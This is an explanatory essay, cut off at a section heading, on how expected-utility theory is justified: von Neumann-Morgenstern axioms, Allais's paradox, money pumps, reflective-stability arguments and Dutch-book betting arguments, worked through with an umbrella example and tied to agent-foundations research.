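# Deriving probability or assuming it: the foundations of expected-utility decision theory

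## What a foundation for decision-making assumes and what it derives

Decision theory asks how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose among options without knowing how each will turn out. The standard answer is expected-utility theory. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good the agent finds it, and each way the world might be a probability, a number for how likely it is. The agent ought to prefer the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

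The expected-utility rule takes only simple arithmetic to apply, but theorists have spent a century proving theorems to show why anyone should follow it, beginning with an essay Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. These theorems start from different assumptions. Some assume probability and derive utility, others assume utility and derive probability, and a few start only from the agent's preferences and derive both.

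### One choice, worked through

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker can't control the weather, and its two possibilities, rain and no rain, are the *states*. States are ways the world might be, described so that exactly one holds. An *outcome* is what the walker ends up with, and an *act* yields one outcome in each state. This division comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes it as now standard.

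| Act | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | comfortable stroll, 0.7 | comfortable stroll, 0.7 |
| Leave it at home | very comfortable stroll, 1 | miserable wet stroll, 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. Let *p* be the probability of rain. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), which is 0.7 for any *p*. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 − *p*. Carrying the umbrella is therefore better when *p* exceeds 0.3. At a 40 per cent chance of rain, for example, carrying it has an expected utility of 0.7 and leaving it has 0.6.

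The numbers assigned to the weather must obey the three laws of a probability function, which the philosopher Edward Elliott states in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. The event that some state or other holds has probability 1, no event has a probability below 0, and when two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

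Without this last law, additivity, the weighted sum can rank the same options differently depending on how one draws the table. Suppose the walker believes in rain to degree 0.4 and in dry weather to degree 0.8, while remaining certain (degree 1) that it will be one or the other. Leaving the umbrella now scores 0.8. Carrying it scores 0.28 + 0.56 = 0.84 if the walker adds up the two columns, so the umbrella wins. But the umbrella's outcome is the same in both columns, so the walker could also merge them into a single column of certainty, where the umbrella scores 0.7 and loses. Elliott's general point is that such choices about the table make no difference to the weighted sum only if the weights are additive, so the rule already relies on the laws of probability before anyone has argued for them.

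### Where the numbers get their authority

We start with the 0.7. The walker ranks the three outcomes, and any three numbers in the right order record that ranking equally well. But the decision depends on which numbers we use. With 0.2 instead of 0.7, the umbrella would be worth taking only if the chance of rain were above 80 per cent; with 0.9, any chance above 10 per cent would be enough. The rule therefore needs a scale that represents the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, as well as their order.

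Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to build such a scale using lotteries, which are options described only by the probabilities of their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holiday destinations, but it also applies to the walker. We offer the walker a lottery between the best stroll and the worst, and adjust the chances until it seems exactly as good as the comfortable stroll. If that happens at a 0.7 chance of the best, the comfortable stroll has utility 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so utilities of 10, 17 and 20 give the same 0.3 test. But this method uses probabilities to measure utility.

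The probability of rain needs its own justification. In a casino the game fixes the chances, and economists call such a choice one under *risk*. In the Encyclopedia's example, a mountaineer has good regional weather statistics but must still judge whether the data are sound and whether they apply to today. Economists call this *uncertainty*. The walker facing it has a *degree of belief* in rain, a measure of how strongly an agent believes something, whether or not it obeys the three laws. An argument is therefore needed to show that degrees of belief should obey them.

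The rule to multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results still needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides the arguments for it into two types, long-run statistical arguments and representation theorems. The long-run argument is the more natural one. If it rains on 40 per cent of mornings, a thousand mornings with the umbrella bring 700 units of utility and a thousand without it bring about 600. Over ten mornings, however, a walker who always leaves the umbrella at home ends up with more utility than one who always takes it about one time in six.

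Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, raises two objections here. The first is that a sequence of choices can be good overall and still contain bad ones, so the merit of the sequence does not show that any particular choice in it is good. The second is that no finite sequence makes the total certain. One policy makes a good total very likely, another offers the best possible total, and a third guards against the worst. Ranking them requires a principle for trading the probability of a total against its size, and Easwaran argues that this looks very much like assuming the expected-utility principle itself.

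### The circle

The usual argument that the walker should maximise expected utility is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, so it assumes that the agent's uncertainty already obeys the laws of probability. The usual argument that degrees of belief should obey those laws is the *Dutch book*, which says that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that each seem acceptable but together lose in every state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, and scholars still dispute what he meant it to show. The familiar form of the argument assumes that the agent prices a bet at their degree of belief times the stake, which is expected-utility reasoning with money in place of utility.

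Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, concludes that the best-known argument for utility presupposes probability and the best-known argument for probability presupposes utility, so the two together give no good reason to accept both. The criticism is fair but easy to overstate. Anyone who already accepts either probability or utility gets an argument for the other, so only a sceptic who accepts neither is left without a reason to accept both.

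The same problem arises for an observer who tries to infer an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes an agent choosing between two medical treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter raises the probability that the variable takes one value until the agent switches treatments. At that point the two expected utilities are equal, so an observer who knows the agent's utilities can solve for its beliefs about the treatments. In the simpler case of the walker, an observer who knows the utilities in the table can infer from the choice to take the umbrella that the walker's degree of belief in rain is at least 0.3. If the utilities are unknown, the observer can infer very little, since the walker may expect rain or may merely hate getting wet. Levine notes that it is impossible to recover both goals and beliefs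 from behaviour without further assumptions.

### Representation theorems

A representation theorem supplies those further assumptions. It starts from a *preference relation*, the agent's ranking of options by "at least as good as". The agent strictly prefers one option to another if the ranking holds in only one direction, and is indifferent between them if it holds in both. The theorem then shows that if the relation satisfies certain axioms, there are numbers that reproduce it.

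The simplest example involves no uncertainty. It has a finite set of options and two axioms. *Completeness* requires the agent to rank any two options, if only as equals. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. One can then order the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and number the places. Conversely, any ranking that numbers reproduce must be complete and transitive, because "greater than or equal to" is. Theorems about expected utility have the same structure but require more, since the probability-weighted sums of the numbers must reproduce the ranking.

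Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms hold if and only if an expected-utility representation exists. Savage's theorem, and the one that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's theory, show only that the axioms are sufficient for one. With two states and a 0.4 probability of rain, for example, the walker maximises expected utility but violates Savage's axioms, because one of them requires events of arbitrarily small probability. Violating an axiom like this one therefore does not prove that an agent fails to maximise expected utility.

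Writers often add that the numbers are "unique". For utility, this means unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The claim is stronger for probability, but it depends on the decision rule. In the usual reading, as Elliott puts it in a paper on irrational agents, the agent's preferences leave only one set of beliefs and utilities with which it could be *an expected-utility maximiser*. Under a different rule, other beliefs fit the preferences just as well. Elliott uses an example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, which multiplies every probability by 9 and adds 1, so that rain gets 4.6 and dry weather 6.4. The new rule multiplies belief by utility in each column as before, but then subtracts the utility once. Carrying the umbrella scores 6.3 and leaving it 5.4. These are nine times the old scores, so every preference stays the same, even though the new "beliefs" break the laws of probability.

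Views also differ on whether probability and utility explain preference or preference explains them. Suppose the walker professes a 0.4 belief in rain, agrees to the utilities in the table, and leaves the umbrella behind. On what Easwaran calls the naive view, probability and utility come first and the walker has made a mistake. On the orthodox view of Savage and Jeffrey, preference comes first and the numbers only summarise it, so the professed figures were not the walker's actual probability and utilities. The expected-utility calculation uses these numbers to derive a choice, while the theorem's proof derives the numbers from preferences. People use such theorems both to explain what beliefs and utilities are and to justify the rules that govern them. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg distinguish these two uses and argue that the theorems can do neither.

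### Three grades of axiom

A proof of this kind is only as persuasive as its axioms, and Demski grades the axioms by how well supported they are. An axiom belongs to the first grade if violating it makes the agent worse off. Transitivity is the standard example. A walker who prefers an umbrella to a raincoat, a raincoat to a hat, and a hat to an umbrella, and who starts with the umbrella, will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the same umbrella, three pennies poorer. This is called a *money pump*. The argument still assumes that an agent who prefers one thing to another will trade accordingly.

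The second grade holds axioms that only seem right. Demski put the independence axiom there because he had no convincing trap that would punish an agent for violating it. The axiom requires an agent comparing two lotteries to ignore whatever they have in common. An axiom can move up if someone finds such a trap. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski tried to find traps for as many axioms as possible and obtained a version of Jeffrey's theory, though with utilities that go beyond the real numbers.

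Axioms in the third grade have no better justification than that the proof needs them. Jeffrey admitted this about one of his own: "The axiom is there because we need it". Savage's axiom requiring events of arbitrarily small probability also belongs in this grade.

Axioms of the first two grades are *rationality axioms*, which supposedly bind any reasonable agent. Those of the third are *structural axioms*, which make the set of options or events rich enough for the proof. It would be odd to call the walker irrational because the weather doesn't divide into ever less probable events. So a theorem that uses a structural axiom cannot by itself show that an agent is irrational. The usual reply is that the richness is easy to add. If the walker imagines a coin tossed repeatedly alongside the weather, each state splits as finely as the proof requires, and the walker's beliefs about rain stay the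 same.

Completeness is harder to classify. Bradley denies that rationality requires it, since people often have no view about how two goods compare, and sometimes should not have one yet. Theorists assume it partly because it makes the proofs easier. Bradley finds more merit in requiring only that incomplete preferences be *extendible*, meaning that the agent could fill the gaps without contradicting the preferences it already has. A theorem about complete preferences would then constrain incomplete ones too. Bradley concedes that the case for extendibility is not decisive, because an agent that runs into a contradiction can revise its earlier judgements. Demski counts completeness as structural in one place and as second-grade in another, which suggests that the line between these categories is not sharp.

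### Why agent foundations asks

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that seeks a mathematical account of what an agent is. *Theory*, a page in a review of AI safety research, lists agency, optimisation and decision theory among the notions the field tries to make precise. Levine illustrates the need for this with a delivery drone that has a friendly goal but a faulty map. The drone will set the pizza down in traffic, so its safety depends on its beliefs as well as its goals. Expected-utility theory already defines both, and Poddar et al. (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found some form of utility maximisation in the vast majority of the technical alignment approaches they sampled. But Levine points out that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation. It also usually places the agent outside the world it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive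 Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this "decoupled" agent with an "embedded" one that is part of its own universe. A derivation is useful here because it states each premise separately, so one can find the premise that a limited or embedded agent cannot meet, weaken it, and see what still follows. Logical induction, a theory of belief for reasoners with limited computation, weakens the betting argument in this way, and Demski hopes to do something similar for preference.

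Others in the field expect less from such a foundation. Expected utility ranks prospects that have already been specified, but an agent inside the world must also work out which prospect each of its acts corresponds to. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats these as separate questions and notes that much of the work on LessWrong, a forum where the field debates its ideas, keeps expected utility fixed and varies the answer to the second question.

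The main theorems differ in what they ask a sceptic to grant at the outset:

| Theorem or argument | What is given | What is derived |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Probabilities; preferences among lotteries | Utility |
| Betting arguments | The value of the stakes; readiness to bet on one's beliefs | The laws of probability |
| Cox's theorem | Plausibility as a real number; conditions on how plausibilities combine | The laws of probability, up to a change of scale |
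| Accuracy arguments | A measure of how far beliefs lie from the truth | The laws of probability |
| Savage | Preferences among acts | Probability and utility |
| Anscombe and Aumann | Known chances; preferences among acts that yield lotteries | Probabilities of the states, and utility |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Preferences among propositions | Probability and utility, neither of them unique in general |
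| Complete class theorem | The value of each policy in each state; refusal of dominated policies | A prior that makes the chosen policy optimal |
| Logical induction | Bets on sentences; traders with limited computation | Degrees of belief that approach the laws of probability over time |

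## Von Neumann and Morgenstern: probabilities given, utility derived

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of utility in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their theorem concerns an agent who ranks lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. For any two lotteries L and M, the agent must also rank their *mixtures*, which yield L with some chance *p* and M otherwise.

### The four axioms

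Completeness and transitivity mean what they meant for plain options, but they now apply to every lottery. The other two axioms concern mixtures.

*Continuity* applies when the agent prefers L to M and M to N. It requires that L mixed with a small enough chance of N is still better than M, and that N mixed with a small enough chance of L is still worse than M. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that risks it. Many people reject this at first, because they think they would not accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

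Under *Independence*, for any N and any *p* above zero, L is at least as good as M if and only if a *p* chance of L (otherwise N) is at least as good as a *p* chance of M (otherwise N).

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The computer does not check whether the axioms are well chosen, and Li's continuity axiom is too strong as printed. It applies even when M is the same lottery as L, and it then requires some mixture of L and N to be preferred to L itself. Independence makes every such mixture worse than L, so only an agent who is indifferent among all lotteries could satisfy both axioms. Requiring strict preferences, as above, removes the problem and leaves the standard proof intact.

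### How the proof builds a scale

With finitely many outcomes and a complete, transitive ranking, some outcome is best and some outcome is worst. For the walker these are the very comfortable stroll and the miserable wet one, and they get utilities 1 and 0. (If the best and the worst tie, the agent is indifferent to everything and any constant will do.)

Measuring utility by lotteries works only if the walker is indifferent between the comfortable stroll and some mixture of the best and worst strolls. The axioms guarantee that such a mixture exists. Independence implies that the walker prefers a larger chance of the best stroll to a smaller one. As that chance rises from 0 to 1, the mixture goes from worse than the comfortable stroll to better, so there is a threshold in between. If the mixture at the threshold were better than the comfortable stroll, then by continuity it would still be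 better with a slightly larger chance of the worst stroll, so it would not be at the threshold. A parallel argument shows that it cannot be worse. The walker is therefore indifferent at the threshold, which is 0.7, and the comfortable stroll gets utility 0.7.

The last step is to show that a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Take a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of the very comfortable stroll, 30 per cent of the comfortable one and 20 per cent of the wet one. By independence, the walker is indifferent if the comfortable stroll is replaced with the mixture that gives a 0.7 chance of the best stroll and a 0.3 chance of the worst. Now only the best and worst strolls remain, and the chance of the best is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71. This is also the lottery's expected utility, 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance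 of the best outcome equal to its expected utility. Since the walker prefers a larger chance to a smaller one, ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces the walker's preferences.

The same indifference shows why only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If another function *v* also represents the walker's preferences, then *v* of the comfortable stroll must equal 0.7 times *v* of the best stroll plus 0.3 times *v* of the worst, so the values of the two end points determine every value between them. Because those two values can be chosen freely, the scale can't be used to compare utility between people. In the Encyclopedia's holiday example, two travellers may have the same preferences over all lotteries involving Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, although one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot.

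The 0.7 also doesn't measure how pleasant the comfortable stroll is. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post, separates how much a person values sure things from the utility that this theorem constructs, which also reflects the person's attitude to risk. A walker who enjoys the comfortable stroll only half as much as the best one, but hates gambling, might match it to a 0.7 chance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Defending the theorem by saying that a sensible agent averages how good the outcomes feel is therefore a mistake.

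### Where probability enters

The laws of probability are part of the definition of a lottery. In Li's code, a lottery is a function together with a proof that its values are non-negative and sum to 1. A wiki page on the Alignment Forum defines gambles recursively: an outcome is a gamble, and so is any probability distribution over gambles. For the walker who believed in rain to degree 0.4 and in dry weather to degree 0.8, leaving the umbrella at home would not count as a lottery, because the degrees sum to 1.2, so no axiom would apply to it.

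The proof also uses the laws of probability at the step from 0.3 × 0.7 to 0.71. There the walker faces a lottery whose prize is another lottery, and the theorem treats this as identical to a single draw with the multiplied chances. The Encyclopedia mentions this as a technical assumption, while Li builds it into the definition of a mixture. But a walker who enjoys or dreads the suspense of two draws might rank the two-stage lottery differently from its one-stage equivalent. The theory can express that preference only if the outcome includes the suspense.

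### The Allais paradox

Most of the dispute over the axioms concerns independence. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people violate it. The Encyclopedia's version uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

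Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 makes $2,400 certain, but prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. No utilities fit both preferences. With the utility of $0 set at 0, the first preference requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second requires the opposite. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so an agent who satisfies independence ignores it. Without that column, L1 is the same as L3, and L2 is the same as L4.

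*On The Independence Axiom* defends these preferences. The shared column guarantees a minimum payoff in the first pair but not in the second, and a person who will receive only one result has reason to consider the whole distribution. Several established theories weaken independence for this reason. Rank-dependent utility, for instance, keeps the axiom only for gambles whose outcomes fall in the same rank order.

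### Money pumps and foresight

The theorem doesn't imply that people with these preferences will come to harm. Showing that they will takes a separate argument, usually a money pump. AI safety writers often cite theorems for the claim that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that any theorem states this.

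Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, insists that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. Under this condition, the familiar money pump fails against the walker who prefers umbrella to raincoat, raincoat to hat and hat to umbrella. The walker holds the umbrella, and a trader will offer first the hat, then the raincoat, and finally the umbrella again for a penny. A walker who thinks ahead knows they would accept the last offer. Taking the raincoat would therefore leave them with the umbrella minus a penny, which they like less than the hat. So the walker swaps the umbrella for the hat, refuses the raincoat, and pays nothing.

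Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. The trader first asks for a penny to go away and leave the walker with the umbrella. If the walker refuses, the trader offers the raincoat for the umbrella, and if that is refused too, the hat. The walker would accept the hat. Foreseeing this, the walker treats the second offer as a choice between the raincoat and the hat, and would take the raincoat. The first offer is therefore a choice between the umbrella minus a penny and the raincoat, so the walker pays, provided that their preference for the umbrella over the raincoat is worth at least a penny. Foresight causes the loss here, because refusing every offer would have kept the umbrella for free.

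Some violations of transitivity contain no cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. To turn these indifferences into such a cycle, Gustafsson either makes one of the cups slightly worse or offers gambles over the cups. Both methods need further assumptions about rationality, and the first assumes a special case of transitivity itself.

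A similar pump works against violations of independence. Suppose an agent with Allais's preferences holds L3 and would prefer a sure $2,400 to the gamble on $2,500 after learning that the winning ticket is among the first 34. A trader says he will offer that swap if one of those tickets comes up, unless the agent pays him a dollar now. The agent knows they would accept the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing L4. They prefer L3 to L4 even at the cost of a dollar, so they pay. If they had kept the dollar and refused the swap, they would have been a dollar richer whichever ticket came up. If the agent would rather keep the gamble at that point, the same trick works with L2 and L1. Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for an agent who is indifferent.

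This argument may be the trap that Demski could not find when he graded the axioms. But it supports only a weak form of independence, on which mixing must not reverse a strict preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern need mixing to preserve the preference. To get this stronger requirement, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a principle of dominance. Gustafsson also argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of the axiom need different defences. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump, in which an agent who violates the axiom will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. This is odd behaviour, but the agent does get something for the money. Some philosophers who want a precautionary approach to climate policy deliberately give up continuity.

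### Sticking to a plan

An agent could also escape these pumps by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*, and *On The Independence Axiom* relies on it. According to the post, the best case for independence is the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that it follows from two conditions: agents carry out their plans, and at each point they consider only what is still possible. An agent who meets the first condition but not the second can violate independence without losing money. The post also claims that foresight alone protects such an agent. Foresight is enough against the simpler pumps, but the agent who paid a dollar to keep L3 was already using it.

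Gustafsson objects that the resolute agent must act against their own preference. When the trader offers $2,400 for the gamble, the agent prefers to accept, and the plan no longer has a purpose because the opening offer has passed. If the agent now prefers to refuse, they have changed their preferences to escape the pump, which suggests that something was wrong with the old ones. A defender can answer that the agent cares about keeping to plans, so the description of the outcome should include this. Gustafsson considers it irrational to value a plan merely because one made it. That reply is a claim about what people may reasonably care about, so the argument for independence is no longer purely formal.

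### Without known probabilities

The transitivity pump involves no chances. The independence pump uses a draw of tickets, but the agent ends up a dollar poorer whichever ticket is drawn, so the loss doesn't depend on how likely each one is. The trader could use the weather instead, offering one exchange now and another if it rains. Such a pump would support the sure-thing principle, a rule about acts in Savage's theory, but it would not supply the probabilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms presuppose. Gustafsson also gives a pump against people who avoid betting on an urn with an unknown mix of colours, but the argument treats the unknown chance as a definite number *p*, which such people might not accept.

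In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz (2022) doubts that money pumps can justify expected utility as a general rule. If outcomes describe everything the agent cares about, including fairness or integrity, many of the required lotteries make no sense, because winning a fair draw can't be a prize in a rigged one. Schwarz suggests starting with an agent who cares only about money, for whom the lotteries are well defined. If the pumps show that this agent should maximise expected utility, then the correct general rule must agree with expected utility in that case, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. Extending the argument beyond lotteries therefore depends on an appeal to simplicity.

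Hammond's theorem goes further. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo (2026) posted a summary written by the AI model Claude and endorsed by Hammond. Hammond considers decision trees that contain both chance events with known probabilities and uncertain states with no given probabilities. The agent must always find at least one option acceptable, judge trees only by the consequences they make achievable, and treat the remainder of a tree as a decision problem of its own. These conditions imply completeness, transitivity, independence and a limited sure-thing principle. If continuity is added, the agent maximises expected utility. Probabilities for the uncertain states also follow if, in addition, the consequences are varied enough and the state does not affect the choice when it has no bearing on what the agent receives. Hammond later derived a similar result from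 the avoidance of regrettable consequences. The 1988 theorem, though, still assumes some known probabilities and derives the unknown ones by comparison with them.

In the comments on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the theorem shows only that one can describe an agent's behaviour with a complete ranking, and Grilo agreed. An agent who finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily looks just like an agent who finds them equally good.

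### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, tries to do without axioms about preference. Its author finds money-pump arguments unconvincing because they assume that agents want money, or have preferences at all. The post starts instead from the idea that agents would choose to keep behaving as they do.

In the post's framework, an agent faces a *scenario*, an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available action. The agent responds by choosing an action or by assigning a probability to each. The axiom of *consequentialism* requires this response to depend only on the list. An agent that always takes the first action satisfies the axiom, and so does one that seeks an expected value as close as possible to 12.

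The axiom of *reflective stability* concerns a retiring leader who must pick a successor. The successor will face a scenario drawn at random, with known probabilities that don't depend on who gets the job. Choosing a successor is itself a scenario, because picking a candidate gives a lottery over outcomes, the average of the lotteries that candidate would produce in the possible scenarios. Suppose one candidate is the leader's double, meaning that in every scenario they would produce the same lottery as the leader. The axiom requires the leader's choice to lead to the same overall lottery as picking the double.

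The proof is geometric. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the sure outcomes. In every scenario the leader chooses one of the available points. A *rejected move* is the arrow from the chosen point to any other available point.

**Lemma 1.** No rejected move is the exact opposite of another. Suppose the leader chooses X in one scenario and rejects X + *d*, and chooses Y in another and rejects Y − *d*. Let a fair coin decide which scenario the successor faces. The leader's double ends up at (X + Y)/2, and a rival who chooses X and Y − *d* ends up at (X + Y − *d*)/2. The leader must pick the double. Now replace the second scenario with one in which every action leads to Y − *d*. The double ends up at (X + Y − *d*)/2, and a rival who chooses X + *d* ends up at (X + Y)/2. With the candidates listed in a suitable order, the leader sees the same two lotteries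 as before but must now choose the other one, which a consequentialist can't do. The lemma already excludes an agent that tosses a coin between two different lotteries, since that agent rejects moves from the midpoint in both directions.

**Lemma 2: the rejected moves form a convex set,** meaning that any weighted average of two rejected moves is also rejected. If we give two scenarios the desired weights and add a candidate who makes both moves, the leader must pick the double instead, and so rejects the average. By Lemma 1, the average isn't zero.

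**Lemma 3: a single hyperplane has all the rejected moves on one side or on its surface.** Reversing every rejected move gives a second convex set, which by Lemma 1 doesn't overlap the first. By a standard theorem, a hyperplane (in the triangle, a line) separates the two sets. It passes through zero because both sets contain arbitrarily short moves. The direction at right angles to it assigns each outcome a number, which is its utility. No rejected move increases expected utility, so the leader always chooses a lottery that maximises it. The post also shows that this hyperplane is unique.

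Some rejected moves may lie in the hyperplane, where expected utility is tied. Repeating the argument there gives a second utility function to break ties in the first, then a third if necessary, until no ties are left. The resulting agent is never indifferent between two different lotteries, and with three or more outcomes it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Such a walker would strictly prefer either the comfortable stroll or the 0.7 lottery, and 0.7 would only mark the point where the preference switches. A final lemma proves the converse, that every such maximiser is reflectively stable.

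The theorem assumes neither transitivity nor independence, but it still assumes that the agent is given lotteries. The scenarios have known probabilities, and the laws of probability combine each stage into a single lottery. Lemma 1 holds only because the leader sees the combined lotteries and not how they arose. A resolute chooser, who looks at how they arose, violates the first axiom, so a critic of independence has little reason to accept that axiom. The author concedes that real agents aren't given lotteries and must work them out, but hopes that a similar theorem applies to thought, since adopting a plan is somewhat like choosing the agent one will be a moment later.

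In the comments, a reader argued that the first axiom is trivial if outcomes include the action itself, because every agent then satisfies it, and false otherwise, because people violate it whenever they climb a mountain for the sake of climbing. The author replied that an outcome is an element of a finite set, which one must choose so that any action could in principle lead to any outcome. Climbing a mountain would then count as an outcome, and the actions would be something like signals to the muscles. The reader answered that a dancer, or a passenger after a long flight, may want to move their legs for its own sake. The author had already granted that caring directly about actions breaks the theorem, and that theorems about behaviour alone can't describe human values.

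## Betting arguments: values given, probability derived

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the chances and needs a scale of value. In a betting argument, the agent already knows what every payoff is worth, and the argument restricts the degrees of belief it may hold. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy found this argument independently. According to Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey's 1926 essay appeared only in 1931, after his death. De Finetti had worked out his version by April 1928 and published first, in 1930.

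### Two tickets on the weather

Suppose the walker has to name a price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. A bookmaker then decides how many tickets change hands, and whether the walker buys or sells them. The price, as a fraction of the payoff, is the walker's *betting quotient* for rain. Gillies uses the example of a share dealer to explain why the bookmaker chooses whether the walker buys or sells. A dealer will quote a low price if they know the customer wants to sell, and a high price if they know the customer wants to buy. If they can't tell, they have to quote what the share is really worth. The walker likewise has to name a price that matches their degree of belief.

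Suppose the walker believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. The bookmaker sells them a $1 ticket on each outcome, for $1.20 in all. Exactly one ticket pays, so the walker loses 20 cents whatever the weather. The walker from the opening section, who believed in rain to degree 0.4 and in dry weather to degree 0.8, would also pay $1.20 and lose 20 cents. The walker also loses if the degrees add up to less than 1. At 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the walker for 80 cents and collects $1. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses 0.51 on each side, which costs the agent only two cents. The loss grows as the sum of the degrees moves further from 1, and researchers who test language models use it as a score.

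### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, called a set of betting quotients *coherent* if no Dutch book exists against it. The theorem is that quotients are coherent if and only if they obey the laws of probability. Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, states it in terms of extension: a set of quotients is coherent if and only if it extends to a finitely additive probability over all the events in question. The agent therefore need not have set a quotient for every event. A walker whose only quotient is 0.6 on rain is coherent, because adding 0.4 on no rain gives a probability.

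For each law of probability, there is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for a walker who breaks it. If the walker prices a $1 ticket on an event that is certain to happen above $1, the bookmaker sells it to them, and if they price it below $1, the bookmaker buys it. If they price a ticket on rain at minus 10 cents, they pay the bookmaker 10 cents to take it and also owe the bookmaker a dollar if it rains.

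The argument for additivity uses three tickets. Suppose rain comes as either drizzle or downpour, never both, and the walker's quotients are 0.3 for drizzle, 0.3 for downpour and 0.5 for rain of either kind. The bookmaker sells the walker the first two tickets and buys the third from the walker.

| State | Drizzle ticket (bought) | Downpour ticket (bought) | Rain ticket (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
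| Drizzle | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Downpour | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs cancel in every state, so only the prices matter. The walker paid 60 cents and received 50, and so loses 10 cents. In general, with quotients *a* and *b* for two exclusive events and *c* for their union, these trades leave the walker with *c* − *a* − *b*, which is a loss if *c* is less than *a* + *b*. If *c* is greater, the bookmaker reverses every trade, and the walker loses *c* − *a* − *b* instead. The walker avoids a loss in both cases only if *c* = *a* + *b*.

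The converse theorem is that no such book can be made against quotients that obey the laws. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved it separately in 1955. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that the proof works by taking expectations. If the quotients are probabilities, every bet at those quotients has an expected gain of zero, calculated with the agent's own probabilities, and so does any finite collection of such bets. A collection that lost in every state would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists. The betting argument needs the converse too, because if agents who obeyed the laws were open to the same losses, those losses would be no reason to obey.

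Albanese identifies the theorem with a basic result of mathematical finance, that prices allow no riskless profit if and only if some assignment of probabilities makes every trade fair. The version Albanese proves rules out slightly more than a Dutch book. De Finetti's coherence excludes only sets of bets that lose in every state, while Albanese's version excludes any set that might lose and can't win, and its probabilities are all above zero. For example, a walker who gives rain a probability of 0 will give away a ticket that pays out if it rains. This isn't a Dutch book, because the walker loses nothing on a dry day, but it is dominated by refusing, which is as good on a dry day and better on a wet one.

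### What the argument assumes

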